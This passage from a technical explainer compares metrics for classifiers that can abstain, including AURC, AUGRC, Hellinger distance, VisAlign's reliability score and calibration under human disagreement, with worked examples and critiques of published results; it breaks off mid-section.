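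Failure AUROC, the percentage used in the earlier comparisons of confidence scores, measures only the ranking. It is how often a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Two errors and eight right answers make 16 pairs. A's error at rank 10 is below all eight right answers and its error at rank 1 is below none, so eight pairs are in the correct order. Each of B's errors is below four right answers, so eight of its pairs are also in the correct order. Both classifiers have a failure AUROC of 0.5, which is what random confidence scores would get on average.

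Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a different area, AUGRC. It replaces selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the errors by the number of all images instead of the number of accepted ones:

G_k = (errors among the k most confident answers) / N

AUGRC = (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_N) / N

AUGRC is the share of all images on which the user receives a wrong answer, averaged over the thresholds. It is 0.11 for both A and B. A lets through one more error than B at coverages from 10% to 40% and one fewer from 60% to 90%, so the differences cancel. They don't cancel in AURC, which divides errors by the number of accepted images, so an error counts more at low coverage.

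The exact value depends on how the tester computes the area. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.10 instead of 0.11. The difference is tiny on large test sets but can still reverse a close comparison.

### Five requirements for a metric

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

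1. It depends both on how often the classifier is right and on how well the confidence score ranks its answers.
2. If one of these improves and the other stays the same, the metric improves.
3. It measures the quality of a ranking by the number of swaps needed to reach the perfect order.
4. It works with any confidence score, including one from a separate model.
5. It works with measures of error other than right or wrong.

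Failure AUROC fails the first requirement because it ignores accuracy. AURC fails the second and third. To see how, take a classifier C that makes three errors on the ten images, at ranks 4, 5 and 6:

| | A (errors at 1, 10) | B (errors at 5, 6) | C (errors at 4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Excess AURC | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
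| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

C is less accurate than A and ranks its answers worse, yet it has the better AURC. Traub and colleagues constructed a similar case with 20 predictions. AUGRC rules this out, because for a classifier with accuracy a it equals

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

Raising either the accuracy or the AUROC lowers AUGRC. The formula also means that AUGRC is half the chance that, for two test images drawn at random, the classifier gets both wrong, or gets only one wrong and gives that one the higher score.

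*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that, by the same formula, AUGRC must rank two confidence scores for the same classifier in the same order as failure AUROC does, because the classifier's accuracy is the same for both. The paper therefore reports AUROC together with the result at one threshold, and does not treat AUGRC as independent confirmation.

### How much a confident error should count

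*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC is an error rate that weights each error by −ln(1 − q), where q is the share of images with a lower confidence score. AUGRC weights each error by q.

| Position of the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the ranking (q = 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
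| Top 10% (q = 0.9) | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Top 1% (q = 0.99) | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Top 0.1% (q = 0.999) | 6.9 | 0.999 |

When images are ranked from most to least confident, AURC weights an error at the 0.1% mark ten times as heavily as one at the midpoint, and AUGRC weights it twice as heavily.

The heavier weighting suits a system that will answer only on its most confident images. Raising the threshold removes other errors but leaves the most confident ones, which nobody reviews. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, chose excess AURC over AUGRC for this reason. Their classifiers detect malicious phone apps, and an analyst never looks at an app that was confidently misclassified. The two metrics ranked their methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

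AUGRC is the better choice when the threshold has not been chosen yet and every wrong answer does about the same harm. If a classifier answers on only one image and gets it wrong, its selective risk is 100%, but the user has received only one wrong answer.

The model with the better AURC and AUGRC is not always the better choice. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict share prices. The first is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but it reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, so an investor who acts only on the 0.6 predictions never loses. The first model has the better AURC, 0.05 against about 0.23, and the better AUGRC, 0.025 against 0.18. The second has the better failure AUROC, a perfect 1 against 0.5.

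*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application* (2019) argues against using AUROC to compare different classifiers. Each abstention sends the case to a larger model or an expert, or makes the system act cautiously, so low coverage is a drawback. Whether this objection holds for the two share-price models depends on Chow's costs. With a cost of 1 per error and d per refusal, the 95% model, which always answers, has an average cost of 0.05 per prediction, while the 40% model, which refuses 60% of the time, has an average cost of 0.6d. The 40% model is better only if d is below about 0.083.

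### Rankings on real images

Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters in practice. They used each to rank 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, including house numbers, wildlife photographs and tissue slides. To check that the rankings did not depend on a few test images, they repeated the comparison on 500 random resamples of each test set. The top three scores differed between AURC and AUGRC on five of the six datasets.

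On CIFAR-10, the reserve from Deep Gamblers, which treats classification as a bet, came eighth by AURC but third by AUGRC. An entropy score from Monte Carlo dropout came seventh by AUGRC but fifth by AURC, ahead of Deep Gamblers, even though its classifier was less accurate and its ranking was worse. Only four of the Deep Gamblers network's 446 errors were among the most confident 27% of its answers, but those four raised its AURC considerably.

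Both methods made their most confident errors on photographs that were highly ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC can therefore give its heaviest penalties to answers that a person might defend. AUGRC also penalises these answers, but less heavily.

The experiment doesn't show that the score ranked best by AUGRC works best for users, since that depends on their thresholds and costs. The ranking also stayed much the same on some datasets, and on the tissue slides all 13 scores kept their positions. Recent studies often report both areas, as *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) does.

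Comparing classifiers by AUGRC also takes many labels, which is a serious expense if only specialists can label the images. To find the more accurate of two classifiers, a tester needs labels only for the images on which their answers differ. With AUGRC, an image that both get wrong can still affect which one scores better, because one classifier may have been more confident about it. In ten tests with pretrained image classifiers, Kuboyama needed 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels to identify the best confidence score with certainty. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%.

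### The distance from a perfect ranking

Excess AURC measures how far a classifier falls short of a perfect ranking, but not why. Rabanser and Papernot study the shortfall at each level of coverage. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, the highest possible accuracy on the accepted images at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a

a / c if c > a

They call this the perfect-ordering bound, and they call the difference between it and the classifier's actual accuracy the selective-classification gap. For classifier A above, the gap is 25 percentage points at 40% coverage and zero at 90%. The average gap over all coverages equals excess AURC.

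Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper limit on the gap with five parts:

- irreducible ambiguity in the images or their labels
- a network too simple to learn the best rule
- a confidence score that ranks answers badly
- chance variation in a finite set of images
- practical problems, mainly incomplete training and a change in the kind of images.

Better engineering or more data can reduce all of these except ambiguity. Suppose a test set has 80 clear digits and 20 marks halfway between a 4 and a 9, with ten of the marks labelled 4 and ten labelled 9. The best possible classifier gets the 80 digits and about ten of the marks right, so its accuracy is about 90%. The perfect-ordering bound allows 100% accuracy at about 90% coverage. To reach it, the classifier would have to accept the marks it guessed correctly and refuse the others, although nothing in the images distinguishes the two groups.

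The best the classifier can do is rank all the marks below the clear digits. At 90% coverage it accepts ten marks and gets about five wrong, so its accuracy is 94.4%. The 5.6-point gap from perfect accuracy comes entirely from ambiguity. At 80% coverage the classifier refuses every mark, so the gap disappears.

Rabanser and Papernot looked for these effects in photographs. To test the effect of ambiguity, they used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, and drew separate curves for the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the noisiest labels. Accuracy at a given coverage fell as the labels got noisier. This fits their account but doesn't isolate ambiguity, because photographs that people label inconsistently may also be blurred or unusual, and so harder for a network for other reasons.

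In other tests, larger networks came closer to the bound than a small one on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the gap to the bound grew with the strength of the corruption, and a cancer-detection network also showed a gap on slides from a different hospital. Confidence scores therefore became less useful for avoiding errors as the classifier made more of them.

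Together, the five parts give only an upper limit on the gap. One change can affect several of them. A larger network, for instance, may both classify better and rank its answers better.

### What the recorded label leaves out

All these metrics use only an image's rank and whether the classifier's answer was right. Suppose half of all people call a dark photograph a tiger and half call it a bear, and the recorded label is "tiger". A classifier that answers "tiger" with a confidence of 0.99 gets full credit. If the label were "bear", the same answer would count as a confident error, which AURC weights most heavily, even though people's opinions and the classifier's behaviour would be the same.

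A classifier can even score worse for having low confidence in an image that people disagree on. Suppose classifier B labels this photograph "tiger" with little confidence, which places it at rank 7. If the photograph moved to rank 1, B would be most confident about the image that people disagree on most. But B's two errors would move down to ranks 6 and 7, so its AURC would improve from 0.15 to 0.11 and its AUGRC from 0.11 to 0.09.

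Over many images, this effect depends on where the labels come from. If each label is one random person's answer, a classifier will be wrong on about half of the photographs that people split evenly on, and the metrics will penalise it for being confident about them. If the label is the majority's answer, a classifier can be right on every image that people split 60 to 40. If the label comes from the original photograph before someone darkened it, the classifier may be right on images that nobody can recognise. A classifier can therefore have a good AURC or AUGRC without taking any account of what people can see.

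Accuracy can hide such differences too. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compared networks trained on the full range of annotators' answers with networks trained on a single label per item, on three datasets of images and text. Training on the full range gave equal or better accuracy. It also brought the outputs an average of 32% closer to the annotators' answers, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The networks' uncertainty also followed the annotators' disagreement much more closely.

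The right-or-wrong record also omits how harmful each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that swapping two errors of different severity in the ranking leaves AURC and excess AURC unchanged. A skin classifier could receive the same score whether it is most confident when it calls a melanoma harmless or when it calls a harmless mole a melanoma. The proof covers any metric that uses only the order of right and wrong answers, including AUGRC in its usual form.

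AUGRC's fifth requirement partly solves this problem by letting a tester replace the 0 or 1 for each image with the cost of the answer, or with the share of people who disagreed with it. The tiger-or-bear photograph would then count as half an error whichever label someone had recorded. However, this method rewards agreement with people. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that metrics comparing a model's outputs with the distribution of human judgements do not measure the quality of its decisions.

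## Scoring abstention against human answers

A classifier can score well on AURC and AUGRC even when the images it is least confident about are quite different from the ones people find hard to classify. To detect this, a tester has to compare the classifier's outputs or actions with people's answers. VisAlign does so with both a distance between two distributions and a points total.

### The Hellinger distance

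For each image, Lee and colleagues compare the distribution of human answers over eleven options (ten mammals and "abstain") with the classifier's eleven outputs. They use all eleven because two classifiers can both assign 0.7 to "tiger" for a clear image of a tiger but split the remaining 0.3 differently. One might put it all on "abstain", and the other might put 0.1 each on zebra, elephant and giraffe.

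They chose the Hellinger distance. With human shares p_1 to p_11 and classifier outputs q_1 to q_11, the standard formula is

distance = √[(√p_1 − √q_1)² + … + (√p_11 − √q_11)²] / √2

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Because the shares add up to 1 on each side, the formula simplifies to

distance = √[1 − (√(p_1 · q_1) + … + √(p_11 · q_11))]

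Lee and colleagues prefer it to two common alternatives:

total variation = (|p_1 − q_1| + … + |p_11 − q_11|) / 2

KL divergence = p_1 log(p_1 / q_1) + … + p_11 log(p_11 / q_11)

Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. KL divergence has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if the classifier assigns zero probability to an answer that even one person chose, which is a good reason to avoid it for extreme outputs.

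Suppose half of all people call a dark photograph a tiger and half abstain. Four possible sets of outputs compare as follows:

| Classifier's outputs | Hellinger | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger 0.5, abstain 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tiger 0.9, abstain 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| tiger 1 | 0.54 | 0.50 | infinite |
| tiger 0.5, bear 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | infinite |

The last two rows show an advantage of the Hellinger distance over total variation. Total variation is 0.50 for both classifiers, although only the last one assigns probability to an animal that nobody saw.

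### Images with a single right answer

That advantage disappears when an image has only one right answer, as in seven of VisAlign's eight categories. The human share is then 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest. If q is the classifier's output for the right answer, the three measures become

Hellinger distance = √(1 − √q)

total variation = 1 − q

KL divergence = −log q

None of them depends on how the classifier spreads the remaining probability. The two tiger classifiers both output 0.7 for "tiger" and both get a Hellinger distance of 0.40, so the metric fails to distinguish them in the example that Lee and colleagues use to motivate it.

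Lee and colleagues also give a numerical example with three answers. The human distribution is [1, 0, 0], and two classifiers output [0.3, 0, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.4, 0.3]. Both classifiers have a KL divergence of 1.20, a total variation of 0.70 and a Hellinger distance of 0.67 from the human distribution. Lee and colleagues state that the KL divergence is the same for both, but they incorrectly state that the Hellinger distance differs.

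The formula printed in the paper probably explains the mistake. It adds up the absolute differences between the square roots, whereas the standard formula squares the differences, adds them and takes the root of the total. The printed formula gives 0.91 and 1.15, which do differ, but 1.15 is outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. The published results fit the standard formula. One classifier has a distance of 1.000 on all four must-abstain categories, which is what the standard formula gives when the "abstain" output is zero. The printed formula would give at least 1.41.

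For these seven categories, a reader can therefore convert a distance back into the output for the right answer. On a single image, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an output of 0.56, and a distance of 0.8 to an output of 0.13.

Other metrics do distinguish the two tiger classifiers. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses a soft Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the human shares and the classifier's outputs. The classifier that puts 0.3 on "abstain" scores 0.18, and the one that spreads 0.3 over three wrong animals scores 0.12. Lower is better, so the classifier that puts 0.3 on wrong animals ranks higher, although VisAlign treats a wrong name as more harmful than an abstention.

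The Wasserstein distance can reflect that difference in harm because it weights each bit of probability by how far it has to move. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from annotators who disagree, uses it for answers on a numerical scale. A tester could adapt it to abstention by setting the distance between a mammal and "abstain" to 0.5 and the distance between two mammals to 1. The first tiger classifier would then score 0.15 and the second 0.30.

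### A better score for false certainty

With a single right answer, the Hellinger distance also favours overconfident outputs. Suppose a classifier cannot distinguish tigers from jaguars in certain pictures, 60% of which show tigers and 40% jaguars. It should refuse these pictures. It could claim to be certain of "tiger", or it could output the true odds. The table gives the average score of each choice over many such pictures. Lower is better in every column.

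| Outputs | Hellinger | Total variation | KL divergence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.80 |
| tiger 0.6, abstain 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

A classifier scores better on Hellinger distance and total variation if it claims certainty, but better on KL divergence and the Brier score if it gives the true odds. Lee and colleagues criticise classifiers for overconfidence, but tuning a classifier to lower its Hellinger distance on these categories could make it more overconfident.

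This problem does not arise on the uncertain images, because the tester has the full human distribution and all four measures are lowest when the outputs equal the human shares. But no single person would get a low distance. If people split evenly between "tiger" and "abstain" on a photograph, someone who gives either answer is 0.54 away from the human distribution. The distance therefore measures how well a classifier predicts a population's answers. A tester who wants to judge the classifier's behaviour on one image needs a score for actions.

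### The reliability score

VisAlign's second metric, the reliability score, awards points for what the classifier does. The classifier abstains if its "abstain" output exceeds a threshold, and otherwise returns the mammal with the largest output. Each image then earns points as follows, where c is the cost of a wrong class:

| Image | Right class | Wrong class | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must-classify | +1 | −c | 0 |
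| Uncertain, more than half of people named the animal | +1 | −c | 0 |
| Uncertain, half or fewer named it | 0 | −c | +1 |
| Must-abstain | none exists | −c | +1 |

The cut-off of one half for uncertain images can be changed, but any cut-off discards most of the human distribution. If 68 of 134 people name the tiger, a correct answer earns a point and abstaining earns nothing. If 67 name it, the rewards are reversed. The margin of error for an evenly divided image is nearly nine percentage points, so the scoring of many images near the cut-off depends on chance.

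The cut-off also applies only to the share of people who name the animal in the original photograph. If 60% of people mistook a darkened tiger for a bear, the score would reward abstaining, although most people had answered. Such cases should be rare in VisAlign, where people seldom hesitate between two animals.

For an image that is certain to be must-classify, the cost c has a simple relation to Chow's rule. If the top class is right with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average and abstaining earns 0, so the classifier should answer when

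p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of 9 gives the familiar threshold of 0.9. Lee and colleagues report results for penalties of 0, 450 and 900, and a penalty of 450 gives a threshold of 0.998.

At such costs the total is nearly a count of errors, because

score at cost c = score at cost 0 − c · (number of wrong classes)

With 900 test images and no penalty for errors, the score lies between 0 and 900. With a penalty of 450 per error, two errors subtract 900 points, more than the 898 a classifier can gain on the other images. A classifier with two more errors than another therefore always scores lower, however many more images it classifies correctly.

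The formula also gives the number of errors when a classifier is scored at two different costs. One classifier, a ViT network that uses entropy as its "abstain" output, scored 313 at a cost of 0 and −245,837 at a cost of 450. Dividing the difference of 246,150 by 450 gives 547 errors. The score of −491,987 at a cost of 900 gives the same number. The classifier thus returned a wrong class on 547 images (61%), earned a point on 313 and got zero on the other 40.

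The paper's appendix reports very different results for the same classifier. It gave a wrong class on 7% of the images it should classify and 13% of the images it should refuse, which implies between 87 and 99 errors, depending on how the uncertain images are divided. A different abstention threshold might explain the difference. The reliability score can change greatly with that threshold, so a published total is hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported too.

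### A program that always abstains

Both metrics have a more basic weakness, which shows when they are used to score a program that outputs 1 for "abstain" on every image without processing it.

Its Hellinger distance is 1 on the three must-classify categories and 0 on the four must-abstain categories. On the uncertain images it depends on how many people abstained, but it cannot exceed 1. VisAlign's overall figure gives the eight categories equal weight, so the program's average is at most

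(1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 8 = 0.5

Lee and colleagues' main table lists 40 combinations of a network and an abstention method. The best has an average distance of 0.522, so the program beats all of them. Networks pretrained on ImageNet could do better, with a best average of 0.321.

The program's reliability score is at least 400, one point for each must-abstain image, and the uncertain images can raise it to at most 600. The program never returns a wrong class, so its score is the same whatever the penalty for errors. The best classifier in the main table scored 526 with no penalty but made 257 errors, so a penalty of half a point per error puts it below 400. With a penalty of 4.5 points, not even the networks trained on ImageNet score above 400.

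Lee and colleagues treat a total of zero or more as a sign that a classifier meets the user's minimum standard of reliability. A program that abstains on every image always passes this test, but if an error carries a penalty of 900, a classifier that gets 899 images right and one wrong fails. A ConvNeXt network with OpenMax, listed in an appendix, behaved much like that program. It refused 99% of the images it should have classified and nearly all the others.

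Lee and colleagues argue that the distance can stand in for reliability, and they found that it correlates strongly across classifiers with the reliability score at a cost of 900. However, the always-abstain baseline beats every classifier in the main table on both measures, so the correlation may partly reflect how readily each classifier abstains.

Weighting the must-classify and must-abstain groups equally would not solve the problem. The program would still average 0.5 over the two groups, and the classifier with the best overall distance would average 0.496. A metric needs to charge for the images that a classifier should have answered. One simple option is

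net score = share of must-classify images classified correctly + share of must-abstain images refused − 1

A perfect classifier scores 1. Always abstaining scores 0, and never abstaining or abstaining at random scores at most 0. If we use the cut-off to assign the uncertain images to the two groups, the ViT classifier scores 0.62 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.46 and the ConvNeXt entry scores 0.01, using the appendix's figures.

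The net score counts a wrong class on a must-classify image the same as an abstention, so a tester should report the share of wrong classes separately. Including that share in a single total would again require a penalty, and with a penalty of several hundred points, the number of correct answers would again hardly affect the total.

### Rank correlation with human entropy

A rank correlation tests whether the images that divide people most are also those on which the classifier is least certain. The tester ranks the images by the entropy of people's answers, ranks them again by the classifier's entropy, and computes Spearman's correlation. With n images and no ties,

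ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n · (n² − 1))

If the human order of five images is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the classifier's is 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, four images are one place off, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4. That makes ρ equal to 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. A classifier that always abstains produces no ranking, so it gets no credit.

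Singh and Pakrashi use this correlation, as does *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* (2023). *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) uses Pearson's correlation, which compares the entropies themselves instead of their ranks, so a few extremely ambiguous images can strongly affect the result.

Rank correlation ignores how uncertain the classifier is and which classes it is uncertain between. A classifier whose largest output is always between 0.98 and 0.99 can have a perfect correlation and never abstain at a threshold of 0.9. A classifier that splits its probability between camel and giraffe can also match people who are unsure whether the image shows a tiger or a bear.

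Accidental clicks also add noise to the human answers. Singh and Pakrashi count 3,565 unanimous images in CIFAR-10H, which tie for the lowest entropy and each take the average rank of 1,783. A single accidental click among 51 answers moves an image above all of them, a jump of at least 1,783 places out of 10,000. Even a classifier that judged ambiguity perfectly would therefore score below 1.

*Probabilistic Contrastive Learning* deals with the noise by adding a second test, which crops the images to different sizes and checks whether the classifier's uncertainty rises as the crop shrinks. This test requires no human answers, but it shows only that the classifier responds to lost information. People may recognise one small crop and fail on another of the same size.

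Comparing entropies also causes a problem when a survey allows abstention. If everyone abstains on a black photograph, the human entropy is zero. A ten-class network that sensibly gives ten equal outputs has the highest possible entropy, and this lowers its correlation with the human entropy. For such images, the tester should instead correlate the share of people who abstained with the classifier's "abstain" output or its negated confidence score.

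### Tables of unanimity

Singh and Pakrashi also use a simpler comparison, which involves several classifiers. They sort images by whether people all gave the same answer and whether eight networks all returned the same class. The resulting four groups suggest different actions:

| | Networks agree | Networks divide |
|---|---|---|
| People agree | let the networks decide, if they chose people's answer | needless review of an easy image |
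| People divide | hidden ambiguity, since nothing triggers a review | send to an expert |

For images in the table's bottom-left group, no rule based on the networks' agreement could reveal that people had been divided. But the share of images in each group depends on the number of people and networks. For example, adding a weak ninth network would increase disagreement among the networks, which might improve their apparent match with people.

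Some agreement also arises by chance. Suppose people are unanimous on 35% of images and the networks on 85%. If the two were independent, they would still match on 0.35 × 0.85 + 0.65 × 0.15, or about 40% of images. A tester can correct for this with kappa, as in VisAlign's survey.

Accidental clicks often break unanimity in large groups, so a tester with 51 answers per image could instead count an image as divided if at least five people disagree with the majority. If each person clicks the wrong label 2% of the time, accidental clicks would cause fewer than one in 200 clear images to be counted as divided.

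### Where the abstentions fall

The measures so far compare degrees of uncertainty. Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, look at the abstentions themselves. Their program decides from measurements of a video whether two vesicles, which are cell-sized bubbles of fatty molecules, are still joined. A simulator generates the cases and assigns each a level of ambiguity from 0 to 1, and Jhawar and colleagues label a case ambiguous at 0.75 or above. They then compute

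abstain alignment = (ambiguous cases refused) / (all cases refused)

three-way accuracy = (ambiguous cases refused + clear cases classified correctly) / (all cases)

Abstain alignment can differ widely between methods with similar selective risk. In one comparison at about 80% coverage, Jhawar and colleagues trained two methods of abstaining with the same information about ambiguity. The selective risks were 4.35% and 4.58%, but the second method's abstain alignment was 28 percentage points higher. The first method made about as few errors but abstained on many more clear images.

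As a baseline, refusing cases at random would give an alignment equal to the share of ambiguous cases, which Jhawar and colleagues' results imply was roughly a quarter. Abstaining based on the largest softmax output reached an alignment of 34% at 80% coverage, only modestly better than chance, and their full method reached 48%.

A classifier that abstains only once, on an ambiguous image, scores 100% on alignment even if it answers on every other ambiguous image. The tester should also report the share of ambiguous images that the classifier abstained on. Jhawar and colleagues leave out alignment for their most ambiguous subset because every method scores 100% on it.

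Three-way accuracy counts missed ambiguous cases, but it can reward always abstaining. On VisAlign, with the same cut-off, it equals the reliability score divided by 900 when the penalty for errors is 0, so the program that always abstains would score at least 44%.

The simulator's ambiguity level is a setting, like corruption strength in VisAlign, and does not show whether people could judge the case. A tester could score abstentions against human answers by calling an image ambiguous when most people abstained on it. To avoid this majority cut-off, the tester could take the share of people who abstained on each image the classifier abstained on, and use the average as the classifier's alignment score. If a classifier abstains on three images on which 90%, 60% and 30% of people abstained, its score is 60%.

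### Calibration where people disagree

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of poor calibration, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that this measure is flawed when the majority's choice counts as the right answer.

If 60% of people label each of 100 images "tiger" and 40% label it "bear", a classifier that reproduces these shares has a confidence of 0.6. Its accuracy against the majority label is 100%, so its calibration error is 0.4. Removing this error would require a confidence of 1.0, which would not reflect the disagreement among people.

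Baan and colleagues tested this on pairs of English sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. An ideal classifier, whose probabilities equalled the share of people who gave each answer, had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the language model RoBERTa's 0.14. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03, but its average total variation from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The scaling reduced the largest mismatches but made some close matches worse.

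The majority vote causes this problem. If the recorded label were one random person's answer, the ideal classifier would be right on 60% of the tiger-or-bear images and perfectly calibrated. Calibration still wouldn't show whether a classifier's outputs are right for individual images. If everyone says "tiger" for one image and only half do for another, a classifier that gives "tiger" 0.75 on both is calibrated across the two images even though its output is wrong for each.

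Baan and colleagues therefore propose three measures for individual items:

- total variation between the outputs and the human shares, which rewards matching the whole distribution
- the classifier's entropy minus people's entropy, which rewards the right amount of doubt, whichever classes it concerns
- whether the classifier ranks the classes in the same order as people do, regardless of the size of the gaps.

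Entropy differences can cancel out when a classifier is overconfident on some items and underconfident on others. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) avoids this by averaging the absolute differences. It reports several measures because the field has no accepted standard.

A classifier's distance from human answers should also be compared with the distance between samples of people, because the shares in any sample vary by chance. Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 answers for each item and scored them as if they were a classifier's output. VisAlign's 134 answers per image would allow a similar check. If the population splits evenly between two answers for an image, two random halves of 67 people would typically be about 0.05 apart in Hellinger distance. A classifier at that distance from one half would predict its answers about as well as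 the other half does.

### Scores to report together

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of whether people and models think that a text or picture supports a statement, combines accuracy against the majority, two distances between distributions and a rank correlation of uncertainties. For a classifier that can abstain, a similar set would be:

1. On must-classify images, the shares that the classifier gets right, gets wrong and refuses.
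2. On must-abstain images, the share it refuses in each category, because a user who wants drawn zebras classified can then ignore that category.
3. On uncertain images, the average Hellinger distance from the human distribution, next to the distance between two halves of the people surveyed.
4. On the same images, the rank correlation between the share of people who abstained and the classifier's tendency to abstain.
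5. At the chosen threshold, the share of its abstentions that fall on images most people refused, and the share of those images that it refused.

The tester should add a row for a classifier that always abstains. Its first entry would be 0% right, 0% wrong and 100% refused, so the refusals would be visible whatever its average score. The tester should still measure errors against the best available labels, using AUGRC or selective risk at the intended coverage, because a classifier can match people closely and share their mistakes.

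The fourth and fifth scores require a survey that let people abstain, which rules out CIFAR-10H.

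## Whether classifiers hesitate where people do

In the first results on VisAlign, from 2023, classifiers were far from matching people. Lee and colleagues trained networks of five designs (ViT, Swin Transformer, DenseNet, ConvNeXt and MLP-Mixer) on 1,125 ordinary photographs of each mammal. They combined each design with eight ways of computing the "abstain" output, and a program that always abstains can beat the resulting 40 combinations.

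On the 200 uncertain images, the average Hellinger distance between the outputs and the distribution of human answers ranged from 0.54 to 0.77. If people split evenly on a photograph, the answer of one person picked at random from the survey is 0.54 from that distribution, and the expected distance shrinks as agreement grows. People largely agreed on many of these images, so a single person's answer would probably have been closer to the distribution, on average, than the outputs of any of the 40 combinations.

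Over all eight categories and all five designs, nearest-neighbour distance came closest to people, with an average of 0.56. Deep ensembles averaged 0.57 and entropy 0.59. Nearest neighbours won on only two designs, DenseNet and Swin Transformer, but those two gave the lowest averages of all, 0.522 and 0.523. For Swin Transformer, the distances by group were:

| Images | Entropy | Nearest neighbours |
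|---|---|---|
| must-classify | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| must-abstain | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| uncertain | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Entropy did better on the images the classifier should classify, and nearest neighbours did better on the images it should refuse. The other four designs show the same pattern. Lee and colleagues write in their commentary that distance-based scores did better on the images it should classify, but their main table shows the reverse.

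The nearest-neighbour score seems to lead because it raises the "abstain" output for images in general. On ordinary photographs its distance was 0.37, which corresponds to an output of about 0.75 for the right animal, compared with about 0.98 when the same network used entropy. Most of the difference presumably went to "abstain", even for a clear picture of a tiger.

### After pretraining on ImageNet

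Lee and colleagues repeated the test with networks that had already learned from ImageNet. They kept the pretrained settings fixed and trained only the final layer on the ten mammals. For ViT, the change was large:

| Images | Entropy, no pretraining | Entropy, pretrained | Nearest neighbours, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary photographs | 0.261 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| unusual places | 0.556 | 0.107 | 0.588 |
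| adversarial noise | 0.367 | 0.085 | 0.465 |
| unlisted objects | 0.793 | 0.211 | 0.450 |
| hybrids | 0.808 | 0.760 | 0.469 |
| similar unlisted mammals | 0.787 | 0.439 | 0.556 |
| drawings and sculptures | 0.792 | 0.650 | 0.300 |
| cropped or corrupted photographs | 0.671 | 0.262 | 0.452 |
| average | 0.629 | 0.322 | 0.460 |

With entropy, the distance on the uncertain images fell from 0.671 to 0.262. Some of this improvement may come from familiarity, because VisAlign took its uncertain photographs and most of its unlisted objects from ImageNet, and pretraining may have included some of the originals or at least many similar pictures. Familiarity cannot explain the gain on animals in unusual places, because Stable Diffusion generated those images.

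Pretraining hardly improved performance on the hybrids. A creature with a zebra's body and an elephant's head has strong features of two listed animals, and a better network recognises those features more confidently. Drawings pose a similar problem, since a network that has learned what a zebra looks like will tend to recognise a drawn one too. Both results fit the earlier distinction, as pretraining helped far more with images that people cannot make out than with images that they refuse because of the task's rules.

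The classifier closest to people did not make the fewest errors. Pretraining cut ViT's wrong answers with entropy from 547 to 174 out of 900, as calculated from reliability scores at two penalties for a wrong answer. With nearest neighbours, the pretrained ViT gave only 66 wrong answers, but its average distance from people was larger. Lee and colleagues write that pretrained transformers come closest to people with nearest neighbours, but in their table the distance is smaller with entropy for both ViT (0.322, against 0.460 with nearest neighbours) and Swin Transformer (0.344, against 0.385).

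Pretraining did not help every design. With entropy, ConvNeXt's average went from 0.560 to 0.567 and DenseNet's from 0.562 to 0.643, and results for both varied widely between training runs. Other studies had found that pretraining makes networks more robust and better at detecting unfamiliar images, but Lee and colleagues conclude that these benefits don't reliably extend to matching people.

### Images that divide people but not networks

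In September 2026 Singh and Pakrashi published a broader comparison on CIFAR-10H and FER+. They took eight pretrained networks from three families (ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3) and trained them further for each task. The CIFAR-10 training images had one label each, and for FER+ they used the majority's choice. They then compared the networks with the full set of human answers to the test images:

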